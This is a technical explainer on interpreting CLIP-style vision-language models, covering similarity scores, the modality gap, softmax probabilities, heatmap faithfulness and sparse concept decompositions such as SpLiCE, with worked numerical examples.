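# How to interpret CLIP-style vision-language models: similarity scores, heatmaps and prompt tests compared

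## How does a CLIP-style model decide, and what would explain its decision?

A CLIP-style model uses two neural networks to measure how well a picture matches a piece of text. An image encoder turns the picture into an embedding, which is a vector, or list, of several hundred numbers. A text encoder turns the text into an embedding of the same length. The model's output is a similarity score, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, a method from OpenAI that Radford, Kim and colleagues described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained their encoders on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Their best model classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories, with 76.2% accuracy, given only the category names. The largest model in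 Google's SigLIP 2 family reaches 85.0% on the same test, according to *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025).

In 2026 these encoders mostly run in the background. *Clipstral* (2026), which presents a new model of this type from the French company Mistral, lists uses such as searching large image collections, sorting pictures by class name, and removing near-duplicates from datasets. Some image generators use CLIP's text encoder to process the prompt, and *TIE* (2026) analyses how that encoder links adjectives to nouns. Most chat models that accept pictures process them with a separately trained vision encoder, often SigLIP 2. This may become less common, because Brown, Hoang and colleagues found in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) that an encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model does just as well for the same total computation. When a chat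 model does use a separately trained encoder, that encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model, as Yang, Tang and colleagues point out in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

A CLIP-style model outputs a single number, which doesn't show what in the image produced it. A score of 0.28 between a photograph and the words "a photo of a boat" could come from the hull or the water. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) traced some of CLIP's mistakes to the background (a grassy field leads to the answer "croquet ball") and 46.6% of its ImageNet errors to confusion between closely related classes. These faults need different fixes, but the score alone can't distinguish them. Explanations are also used in training. *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026) uses heatmaps, which are attributions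 drawn as colours over the image, to find the region that matches a phrase such as "black car". It then trains CLIP further on those regions, so an incorrect heatmap produces incorrect training data.

### One picture and one sentence

Suppose a CLIP-style model compares a photograph of a boat on a lake with the sentence "a photo of a boat". Its image encoder is usually a vision transformer, a design from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The encoder first cuts the image into square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 14 × 14 pixel patches yields 16 × 16 = 256 patches. A learned matrix turns each patch's pixels into a vector, and the encoder adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The encoder also places an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token starts out identical for every image and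 corresponds to no part of it.

The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, 24 in the "Large" size, and in each layer the vectors exchange information by attention. From every token's vector the layer computes three more: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $u$. The weight that token $i$ places on token $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

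where $d$ is the length of a query vector. The weights from one token sum to 1. The layer adds up the values of all tokens in these proportions and adds the result to token $i$'s own vector. Several such computations, called heads, run side by side in each layer (16 in the Large size), and a small network then processes each token separately.

After the last layer, the encoder keeps only the class token's vector, which by then contains information from the whole image. One more matrix turns this vector into the image embedding. The score does not directly use the final vectors of the 256 patches. Every layer has also mixed information from elsewhere in the image into those vectors, so a patch's position in the grid is only a rough guide to where its information came from.

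Newer models vary the last step. Tschannen and colleagues describe how SigLIP 2, which has no class token, uses a separate attention layer at the end to pool the patches into one vector. *Clipstral* takes the largest value in each dimension across all patch tokens. An explanation method that relies on the class token's attention therefore needs adapting to work on these models.

A separate transformer processes the sentence. CLIP first splits the sentence into words and word fragments from a vocabulary of about 49,000, then adds a start token before them and an end-of-text token after them. In this transformer, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the end-of-text token can draw on the entire sentence. CLIP multiplies that token's final vector by another matrix to produce the text embedding.

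The end-of-text token's attention weights don't reliably show which words mattered. Lee and Choi (2026), in *CLIP Tricks You*, measured these weights in the last layer, on sentences such as "Please segment the player wearing green cleats". The token placed 0.68 of its attention on the start token, 0.14 on the words that described the object, and 0.15 on words such as "please" and "segment". But the start token has nothing before it to attend to, so its vector is the same for every sentence. Treating attention as importance would therefore credit most of the text embedding to a token with no information about the text. Lee and Choi conclude that the end-of-text token captures the meaning poorly, but the weights alone don't establish that, since a large weight on a small value vector adds very little.

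Finally the model scales both embeddings to length 1, which turns their cosine into a plain sum of products:

$$s = v\cdot t=\sum_k v_k t_k$$

with $v$ for the image and $t$ for the text. In principle $s$ runs from −1 to 1, though CLIP's scores for good matches usually sit near 0.3.

### What training rewards

Nobody tells the encoders what any dimension of the embedding should mean. Training takes a batch of $N$ matching pairs, scores every picture against every caption, and adjusts both encoders to lower the contrastive loss:

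$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\gamma\, v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\gamma\, v_i\cdot t_j}}+\log\frac{e^{\gamma\, v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\gamma\, v_j\cdot t_i}}\right]$$

The first term falls when picture $i$ scores higher with its own caption than with the other captions in the batch, and the second term falls when caption $i$ scores higher with its own picture than with the other pictures. The model learns the scale factor $\gamma$ along with its other parameters. Radford and colleagues started $\gamma$ at about 14 and capped it at 100 to keep training stable. They used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch contained over a billion mismatched pairings.

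*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, which trains the model to classify each image–text pair independently as a match or a non-match, instead of scoring it relative to the other pairs in the batch.

Either way, the loss falls whenever the model can tell the right caption from the wrong ones. If most of the other captions describe kitchens and football matches, a stretch of water in the image is enough to pick out the caption about the boat. The formula doesn't require the evidence to come from the boat itself, so it makes sense to ask what a trained model relies on.

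### From scores to a choice

To classify a picture, the user writes one sentence per class, usually by putting the class name into a fixed template such as "a photo of a {class}", and the model picks the sentence with the highest score. This is called zero-shot classification because the classes need no labelled training pictures. The text embeddings are the weights of a linear classifier, as Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision–Language Model Adaptation*. The text encoder produces these weights, whereas an ordinary classifier learns them from labelled examples.

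Suppose the lake photograph scores 0.28 with "a photo of a boat", 0.25 with "a photo of a jetty" and 0.24 with "a photo of a surfboard". These look almost tied. The model multiplies each score by its scale, about 100 in trained CLIP models, and applies the softmax function:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{100\,s_i}}{\sum_j e^{100\,s_j}}$$

Scores of 28, 25 and 24 have exponentials in the ratio 1 : 0.050 : 0.018, which give probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Without the factor of 100, the scores would be 0.28, 0.25 and 0.24, and the probabilities would be about 34%, 33% and 33%.

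The 94% is the boat sentence's share of the probability among the sentences supplied, not the model's confidence that the picture shows a boat. If a fourth sentence, say "a photo of a yacht", also scores 0.28, the boat sentence drops to 48%, although its own score has not changed. Adding 0.1 to every score changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the margins between scores. The odds between two texts are $e^{100\times\text{margin}}$, where the margin is the score of one minus the score of the other, so a margin of 0.03 means odds of 20 to 1 and a margin of 0.01 means odds of less than 3 to 1.

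All of this also applies to SigLIP as people commonly use it. Its training treats each image-text pair separately, but at test time users typically apply a softmax across the candidate classes, as *BiCLIP* (2026) notes. SigLIP also adds a learned constant to every scaled score, which cancels out in the softmax.

### Three things to explain

"Why did the model say boat?" can now mean several things.

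It can be a question about the score: why 0.28 and not 0.15? It can be a question about the margin: why boat and not jetty? Since both scores use the same image embedding, the margin is

$$v\cdot t_{\text{boat}}-v\cdot t_{\text{jetty}}=v\cdot(t_{\text{boat}}-t_{\text{jetty}})$$

and whatever the two text embeddings have in common drops out. Suppose someone paints over the water, and the boat's score falls from 0.28 to 0.23 while the jetty's falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The water explains a good part of the boat's score. It explains nothing about the choice between boat and jetty, because the margin is 0.03 before and after. A heatmap for the single text "a photo of a boat" could light up the water and be perfectly correct about the score, and a reader who wanted to know about the choice would come away misled.

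The question can also be about one part of the input, such as the sail or the word "boat". The answer is then an attribution, a number for how much that part contributed. This is difficult because the score is a sum of products. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, point out that every term multiplies something from the image by something from the text, so a patch contributes only in combination with a text. The usual attribution methods hold one side fixed and spread the score over the other. They produce one map over the picture, or one row of numbers over the sentence, but don't show which word went with which region. Showing that requires a number for every pairing of word and patch, which Moeller and colleagues compute.

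### No attention between words and patches

Some other vision-language models let word tokens attend to image patches inside the network, which produces weights between words and patches that can be plotted, though it is uncertain how much they explain. CLIP has no such weights because its image encoder finishes before the text enters the calculation, and the two sides meet only in the final sum of products. A search engine can therefore embed its pictures once, store the vectors and compare them with any later query. But the image encoder's attention weights are also the same whether the text is "boat" or "surfboard", so a heatmap that responds to the text requires a further calculation. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) compares CLIP with where people look while they listen to a sentence, and had to add an attribution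 method because CLIP yields only what the paper calls "black-box" similarities.

Comparing each patch's final vector with the text embedding is simple but unreliable, because the loss trained only the class token's vector for that comparison. When Lee and Choi ranked the 576 patches of an image by their similarity to a phrase, the patches on the object it described were near the bottom.

The separation also limits what any text can bring out, because the image encoder compresses the picture into one vector without access to the text. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) broke image embeddings down into lists of concept words and found cases where small or off-centre objects were missing from the list. If an object has left no trace in the embedding, no rewording of the prompt will recover it. *Clipstral* reports that every model it evaluated, including its own, scored within 10 points of chance on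 a test of small details in full high-resolution photographs.

Researchers work around these problems in three broad ways. They analyse the similarity scores themselves, comparing them across texts or splitting an embedding into named concepts. They draw heatmaps, which assign an attribution to each image region using attention weights, gradients (how fast the score changes as values inside the network change) or the effect of masking parts of the picture. They also run prompt tests, which keep the picture fixed and vary the text to see how the scores change. These categories overlap. For example, *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) masks patches and words together, and *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the same approach to a medical model.

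### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heatmap that covers only the boat looks right, but it is right only if it matches what the model computed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an invented text classifier that has rigged heatmaps. The maps highlight random content words when the classifier is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions with the maps because they trust the outputs whose maps look sensible, yet none of the maps reflects how the classifier works. So neither users' approval nor their improved decisions can show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people to judge faithfulness directly,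 because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". They rule out scoring explanations against human labels too. For CLIP, that would include checking whether a heatmap stays inside the outline of the object, a check that a faithful map ought to fail if the model used the water.

*Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) shows how hard this is to settle by eye. In its CLIP heatmaps, the highlighted area for "motorcycle" spreads onto the rider, and the area for "boat" includes the surroundings. The paper concludes that CLIP encodes the most prominent object together with its context, and attributes this partly to the separate encoders and the web captions. That may well be right, but the heatmap would look the same whether the model used the water around the boat or the heatmap method smeared colour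 onto it.

Telling them apart requires an intervention. *Concept Regions Matter* uses deletion and insertion tests, which remove or reveal the highest-ranked regions first and track how quickly the model's accuracy falls or recovers. These tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg describe without endorsing. It is at best roughly true of image patches after 24 layers of attention. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since anything simpler than the model leaves something out, so they ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input.

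## What does a similarity score mean?

The simplest way to examine an image embedding is to score it against a list of phrases and rank the phrases by score. Suppose the photograph of the boat on the lake scores 0.27 with "water", 0.25 with "a sail", 0.22 with "blue sky" and 0.15 with "a kitchen". This method takes little compute and gives results in plain English. However, a score of 0.27 doesn't mean that the picture is a 27% match for water. The ranking needs some correction before we can conclude that water is the main thing in the picture, and the scores don't show that the water is why the model answered "boat".

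### Why 0.3 is not a 30% match

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed using the similarity score to grade image captions without any human-written captions to compare them with. Working with CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the smaller models, they never saw a negative cosine, and their values generally ran from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4. To get numbers that look more like grades they stretched the range:

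$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\times\max(v\cdot t,\,0)$$

A caption with a cosine similarity of 0.30 therefore gets a score of 0.75. The factor of 2.5 is meant to make scores easier to read and doesn't change the ranking of positive scores. It can also raise a score above 1, and Hessel and colleagues warn that it suits only the model they used.

Correct captions mostly score near 0.3. In *MODEST-ALIGN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the same size of CLIP on several large collections of captioned pictures. The mean score was 0.305 for COCO, whose captions people wrote while looking at the photographs, and 0.288 for two collections of web captions, CC3M and SBU. About 87% of the COCO pairs scored between 0.25 and 0.35, and only about one in 400 reached 0.40. Liu and colleagues take scores below 0.35 as a sign of weak alignment, which would make 92% of COCO weakly aligned. It seems more likely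 that 0.3 is this model's normal score for a good caption.

Scores for matching pairs can stay this low because the contrastive loss, like the softmax probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores. With a scale factor of 100, small differences are enough. A caption at 0.30 competing with 32,767 captions at 0.15 already gets 99% of the probability, so moving the pair closer together would barely reduce the loss. In SigLIP, the learned constant can offset a shift in all the scores.

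Typical similarity scores also depend on how a model was trained. Eslami and de Melo (2024), in *Mitigate the Gap*, trained several models from scratch on the same 12 million captioned pictures. With an ordinary CLIP, matching pairs averaged between 0.38 and 0.47, depending on the test set. With their modified version, AlignCLIP, the averages were 0.62 to 0.67. AlignCLIP's two encoders share most of their weights, and an extra loss term pushes unrelated images apart. On ImageNet, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.63, while accuracy rose only from 31.4% to 32.8%. Accuracy improved much more on the small-image benchmark CIFAR-100, from 28.1% to 36.5%. For a matching pair, a score of 0.45 would be unusually high from OpenAI's ViT-B/32 but well below average from AlignCLIP, so a threshold chosen for one model can't be applied to another.

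### The modality gap

Part of the reason for low scores is that images and texts occupy separate regions of the embedding space. Researchers call this separation the modality gap and usually measure it between the two averages. For $N$ images and $N$ texts,

$$g=\bar v-\bar t=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} t_j,\qquad \text{gap}=\lVert g\rVert^2$$

Gambetti and Han (2026), in *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image—Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models*, measured a gap of 0.66 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.89 for a SigLIP model on a set of photographs with long descriptions. A gap of 0.66 means the two averages are about 0.81 apart, where every embedding has length 1.

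Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists the competing explanations. Liang and colleagues, who first described the gap in 2022, proposed that each encoder's random starting weights map all its inputs into a narrow cone, a different one for each encoder, and that contrastive training preserves the distance between the cones. Others attribute the gap to the loss itself, to the combination of its scale factor and mismatched pairs, to too little training, or to captions that carry less information than the pictures they describe. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews experiments on these explanations. In some, moving the two groups of embeddings towards each other raised the loss, which suggests that training settles into a local minimum.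 In others, neither the starting weights nor differences in the data accounted for the gap. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) also names the contrastive loss as the key reason.

Eslami and de Melo raised the average score of matching ImageNet pairs from 0.41 to 0.57 by sharing weights between the encoders, with the data and the loss unchanged, so separate weights must be partly responsible for the gap in their setting. The loss seems the best-supported explanation of why the gap persists. It is less clear what causes the gap initially, and *Decipher the Modality Gap* criticizes most of the earlier work for testing its hypotheses on small numbers of pairs.

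For reading scores, the cause matters less than the arithmetic. Write each embedding as its group's average plus a remainder, $v=\bar v+v'$ and $t=\bar t+t'$. Then

$$v\cdot t=\bar v\cdot\bar t+v'\cdot\bar t+\bar v\cdot t'+v'\cdot t'$$

The term $\bar v\cdot\bar t$ is the same for every pair. The term $v'\cdot\bar t$ depends only on the image, so it cancels when we compare texts for a fixed image. But $\bar v\cdot t'$ depends only on the text, so it raises the scores of some phrases relative to others for every image. Only $v'\cdot t'$ depends on both the particular image and the particular text.

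A concept list therefore becomes more informative when each phrase has its own baseline. If "water" scores 0.27 with the lake photograph but averages 0.24 over a thousand assorted photographs, it stands out by 0.03. If "a sail" scores 0.25 and averages 0.17, it stands out by 0.08, and is the more distinctive thing about this picture although it ranks lower. (These numbers are invented.)

### Which shifts change the ranking?

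If the gap is an artefact, closing it ought to help, and the obvious way is to slide the two groups of embeddings together. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, worked out why this can go wrong. The correction, which Liang and colleagues introduced, moves each image embedding and each class's text embedding $t_c$ in opposite directions along $g$:

$$v^{(\alpha)}=v-\alpha g,\qquad t_c^{(\alpha)}=t_c+\alpha g$$

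At $\alpha=0.5$ the two averages coincide, at least before the vectors return to length 1. Multiplying out gives the new score:

$$v^{(\alpha)}\cdot t_c^{(\alpha)}=v\cdot t_c+\alpha\,v\cdot g-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c-\alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

For a given image, $\alpha\,v\cdot g$ and $\alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2$ are the same for every class, so they shift all the scores equally without changing the ranking or the margins. The remaining term, $-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c$, differs from class to class. Sato and colleagues call $b_c=-g\cdot t_c$ the class's bias. Since $g=\bar v-\bar t$, the bias is largest for classes whose text embedding lies close to the average text and far from the average image.

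If the boat scores 0.28 and the jetty 0.25, as before, and their biases are 0.50 and 0.58, then with $\alpha=0.5$ the boat gains 0.25 and the jetty 0.29. The boat's lead of 0.03 becomes a deficit of 0.01. These additions reverse the order in every picture where the boat led the jetty by less than 0.04, even though the pictures themselves are unchanged.

Sato and colleagues tested this on ten image-classification datasets with CLIP ViT-B/32. A small correction often improved accuracy slightly, but at $\alpha=0.5$ accuracy was on average 15.1 percentage points lower than with no correction, even though the modality gap had shrunk at every step. At the settings with the lowest accuracy, 33,804 predictions went from right to wrong and 5,238 from wrong to right. On average, 67.2% of the newly wrong predictions went to just five classes per dataset. Some concentration is unavoidable in the two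 datasets with only ten classes, but ImageNet has 1,000. Sato and colleagues use the term "hubs" for classes that receive a disproportionate share of predictions.

The bias predicts fairly well which classes become hubs. Its rank correlation with the number of predictions per class averaged 0.74. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the formula for $b_c$ leaves out a step used in the experiments, which rescaled the vectors after shifting them. When Sato and colleagues subtracted the bias from the corrected scores, predictions spread out again on all ten datasets, and in most cases some of the lost accuracy came back. Larger models have the same problem. ViT-L/14 lost 10.5 points on average and 22.0 on ImageNet.

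These results don't show that a small gap is harmful in itself. In the same experiments, CLIPRefine narrowed the gap through further training without concentrating predictions in a few classes. *Closing the Modality Gap* links a smaller gap to better clustering. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) argues that the gap makes models less robust, but notes that recent studies find at most a weak effect on ordinary performance. Sato and colleagues also limit their claim to classification with a fixed list of classes.

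The head start that some phrases have can't be dismissed as noise either. Sato and colleagues subtracted each group's average from uncorrected CLIP embeddings, which removes the term $\bar v\cdot t'$. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points on a dataset of flowers and rose by 4.1 on one of satellite photographs. Subtracting a baseline helps show what is distinctive about a picture, but the adjusted ranking is no longer the one the model uses to classify.

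### Probabilities depend on the list

Softmax probabilities don't solve the problem of scale, because each one is only a share among the texts supplied. Here the boat sentence scores 0.28 throughout, with the usual factor of 100:

| Rival texts and their scores | Probability of "a photo of a boat" |
|---|---|
| kitchen 0.15, football match 0.14 | over 99.999% |
| lake 0.27, jetty 0.25 | 71% |
| sailing boat 0.30, yacht 0.29 | 9% |

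In the last row, the other 91% went to texts that also describe a boat. And a high probability doesn't require a good match. If the only candidates are "a photo of a spoon" at 0.17 and "a photo of a tractor" at 0.14, the spoon gets 95%, for a picture with no spoon in it.

This especially affects concept lists, because whoever writes the list decides how finely to divide the concepts. Adding "lake", "waves" and "a calm surface" lowers the probability of "water" even though the evidence for water hasn't changed. Reporting the scores, or the margins between named phrases, is safer than reporting percentages.

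### The top phrase need not be the reason

A concept list describes the image embedding. The model computes the score for "a photo of a boat" from the image embedding and that sentence alone, without using the score for "water."

A small example with three dimensions shows how far apart the two can be. Let the image be $v=(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$ and the texts

$$t_{\text{water}}=(1,0,0),\qquad t_{\text{boat}}=(0,1,0),\qquad t_{\text{jetty}}=(0,\,0.6,\,0.8)$$

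The scores are 0.80 for water, 0.60 for the boat and 0.36 for the jetty. Deleting the water component leaves $(0,\,0.6,\,0)$, which still scores 0.60 for the boat and 0.36 for the jetty. Scaling this vector back to length 1 multiplies both scores by the same number, so the boat stays ahead. The water component therefore doesn't affect the choice between the boat and the jetty, even though water is the highest-scoring description of the picture.

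Real text embeddings overlap, so in CLIP the water would probably contribute something. The amount depends on how closely the water direction aligns with $t_{\text{boat}}-t_{\text{jetty}}$, which the score for "water" doesn't measure. A phrase far down the list could matter more if it separates the two classes. Measuring a concept's contribution requires either splitting the class score into named concepts or changing the picture and scoring it again.

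### Is cosine similarity arbitrary?

A more radical objection is that the cosine between learned embeddings may be meaningless. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models of the kind used to recommend films. Such a model learns a vector for each user and each item, and predicts how much the user will like the item from the dot product of their vectors, without scaling them to length 1.

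Suppose two films have the vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ and a user has $(2,1)$. The predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every film by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3, the films become $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ and the user becomes $(2/3,\,1)$. The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the films is now 0.8. If the training objective depends only on the predictions, both versions satisfy it equally well, so whether the films count as similar is an accident of training. In an extreme case that Steck and colleagues derive, a rescaling that leaves the predictions unchanged makes every film completely dissimilar to every other.

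This argument does not apply to CLIP's image–text scores. CLIP scales both vectors to length 1 inside the training loss, so training adjusts the cosine directly, and stretching one coordinate would change the loss. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) makes this reply and names CLIP as a case where the problem never arises. Steck and colleagues themselves suggest training on the cosine as a remedy. They expect similar trouble in deep networks, where several kinds of regularisation act at once, but they prove their results only for linear models.

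Bouhsine's defence rules out arbitrary rescaling of the coordinates, but it doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. It also applies only to the kinds of comparison made in training. CLIP's loss compares images with texts, never with other images, and Eslami and de Melo argue that this loss therefore isn't enough to give sensible distances between images.

### Calibrating the score

Since the order of the scores is more trustworthy than their size, one remedy is to keep the order and relabel the scale. Gambetti and Han pass the cosine through a curve with two adjustable constants,

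$$\text{calibrated score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,s+b)}}$$

and fit $a$ and $b$ so that the result separates matching descriptions from similar but wrong ones. When $a$ is positive, the curve always rises and every ranking survives.

They checked the result against human ratings. About 51 participants rated each of 25 pairs of a photograph and a long description from 0 to 100. The raw cosines from JinaCLIP, a CLIP-style model that accepts long texts, already correlated with the ratings at 0.92, but were off by 0.32 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because they were too low. Calibration cut the average error to 0.08. Stretching the raw scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1 cut it to 0.11, so most of the error came from the scores' narrow range.

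Twenty-five pairs is very few, and ten of them matched a photograph with a random description, which makes a high correlation easy to reach. Gambetti and Han call the evidence exploratory. They also retrained the last step of the model, which nearly eliminated the modality gap. In JinaCLIP, this lowered the correlation with human ratings to between 0.65 and 0.82, and the share of photographs whose correct description ranked first fell from 79% to between 70% and 76%. That share rose in another model, LongCLIP. Calibrating the score, which leaves the embeddings unchanged, is much safer than moving them.

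Even a calibrated score doesn't show how stable it is. In *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025) hide random patches of the image and random words of the caption, score every combination, and measure the spread of the scores. They then use captions with human ratings to adjust the spread so that it is more often wide when the error is large. For their smaller model, the correlation between spread and error rose from 0.22 to 0.36 on one dataset. It rose in seven of their eight comparisons and fell slightly in the other. These correlations are modest, so a narrow spread is weak evidence that a particular score is right.

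The same masking can be used to find wrong words. If hiding a word raises the score, the word probably doesn't belong. Gomes and colleagues set the threshold on labelled captions so that the false-alarm rate should stay below a chosen limit. With a limit of 20%, the smaller model's rate on new captions was 20.2%, so the control works about as intended. But the model identified the wrong word in only 40% of faulty captions, while an earlier gradient-based method identified it in up to 84%. The guarantee applies to the false-alarm rate over many captions, so it gives little assurance about any single caption.

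### What the ranking is good for

The best evidence that similarity scores are informative comes from comparisons with human judgement. Hessel and colleagues found that CLIPScore ranked captions of everyday photographs more as people do than the standard measures did. Its rank correlation with human judgement was 0.51, against 0.45 for SPICE, which compares a caption with several human-written ones. They also compared correct captions with versions in which one noun had been replaced, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The correct caption scored higher 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So when two literal descriptions of the same image name different objects, the difference in their scores usually indicates which fits the image better. Scores are less reliable when the descriptions differ in word order or negation.

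CLIPScore agrees less with people when a caption's merit isn't visible in the picture. It scored plain descriptions higher than engaging comments written in some personality 80% of the time, while people found the comments more engaging 65% of the time. On captions for news photographs, it matched human choices 65% of the time, compared with 93% for METEOR, an older measure based on shared words. For one picture of a room, CLIPScore gave the higher score to a caption that called it the dining room at Elle Decor. The annotators preferred one that mentioned the Junior League of New York, because the photograph had run with a story about the League's house tour.

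## Can a score be split into named concepts?

A similarity score is a sum of products, so any way of splitting the image embedding also splits the score. Suppose the embedding of the lake photograph is a weighted sum of vectors that stand for concepts, $v=\sum_j w_j c_j$. Then

$$v\cdot t_{\text{boat}}=\sum_j w_j\,(c_j\cdot t_{\text{boat}})$$

and each term is one concept's contribution to the boat score. Replacing $t_{\text{boat}}$ with $t_{\text{boat}}-t_{\text{jetty}}$ gives each concept's contribution to the margin, which a ranked list of phrases can't provide. The algebra is easy. The hard part is finding vectors that add up to the image embedding and deserve the names people give them.

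### A picture as a short list of words

In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) built their dictionary from the embeddings of ordinary words. They took the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, removed near-duplicates, and embedded the rest with CLIP's text encoder.

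Next, SpLiCE centres the embeddings by subtracting the average image embedding from the picture's embedding and the average concept embedding from each concept's, then rescales them all to length 1. This removes the modality gap, which would otherwise keep positive combinations of concept embeddings away from the image embeddings. To check what this subtraction removes, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image embedding into concepts. They got "flickr", "posed" and "pics", so the average seems to encode little more than the fact that the input is a photograph.

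SpLiCE then looks for a few words that add up to the picture. With $z$ for the centred image and the centred concepts as the columns of $C$, it solves

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Cw-z\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_j w_j$$

The first term is small when the weighted sum of the word embeddings is close to the image embedding. The second penalizes the total weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list of words. Weights can't be negative, because it is unclear what "minus tiger" would mean in a description. CLIP also doesn't put opposites in opposite directions. After centring, the embeddings of a word and the same word with "not" in front still had an average cosine similarity of 0.61.

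Here is the calculation with three invented concepts. Let $z=(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$, $\lambda=0.2$ and

$$c_{\text{water}}=(1,0,0),\qquad c_{\text{sail}}=(0,1,0),\qquad c_{\text{lake}}=(0.8,\,0,\,0.6)$$

Scored one at a time, water gets 0.80, lake 0.64 and sail 0.60. The solution gives water a weight of 0.60, sail 0.40 and lake nothing. Once water and sail are in, what remains of the image is $(0.2,\,0.2,\,0)$, whose product with the lake vector is only 0.16. That is below $\lambda$, so adding any lake would cost more than it saved. Now take two classes, $t_{\text{boat}}=(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ and $t_{\text{jetty}}=(0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$:

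| Concept | Weight | Adds to boat | Adds to jetty | Adds to margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| sail | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| lake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| total | | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Water again ranks first, but only the last column shows that it doesn't affect the choice. The examples published by Bhalla and colleagues list only the weights.

The totals are lower than the true scores of 0.96 and 0.48 because the penalty reduced each weight by 0.2. Rescaling the sum to length 1 brings the totals to 0.94 and 0.50. The real method also adds the average image back before comparing the result with a class. Every class score therefore includes an extra term that belongs to no concept and varies in size from class to class.

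### What sparsity costs

Bhalla and colleagues recommend lists of about 10 to 30 concepts, roughly as many as people can take in. With 20 to 35 concepts per picture, zero-shot accuracy fell from 90% to 86% on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007. It fell by one point on a dataset of scenes and not at all on STL10, which has only ten classes. With 512 concepts, as many as the embedding has dimensions, ImageNet accuracy matched CLIP's at 55.2%, but a list that long explains very little.

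SpLiCE loses much more accuracy when the classes are harder to tell apart. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) tested it with its default settings on a different CLIP model, a ResNet-50, and reports a combined accuracy, the harmonic mean over two groups of classes. SpLiCE scored 30% on ImageNet against CLIP's 53%, and 7% against 47% on a dataset of 200 bird species. Bhalla and colleagues had anticipated this problem, because names such as "red-breasted merganser" don't reduce to one or two common words. Adding ImageNet's class names to the dictionary raised accuracy significantly, but a concept that only repeats the class name is a poor explanation of the answer.

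The rebuilt embedding also isn't very close to the original. Its cosine similarity to the original was often no higher than that of an embedding built from random vectors, even though it classified far better. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the missing part is non-semantic, such as camera angle and lighting. Some of it may be, but their examples include the concepts "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw", so named concepts can capture camera work and lighting. Some of the missing part could equally be content that has no short name.

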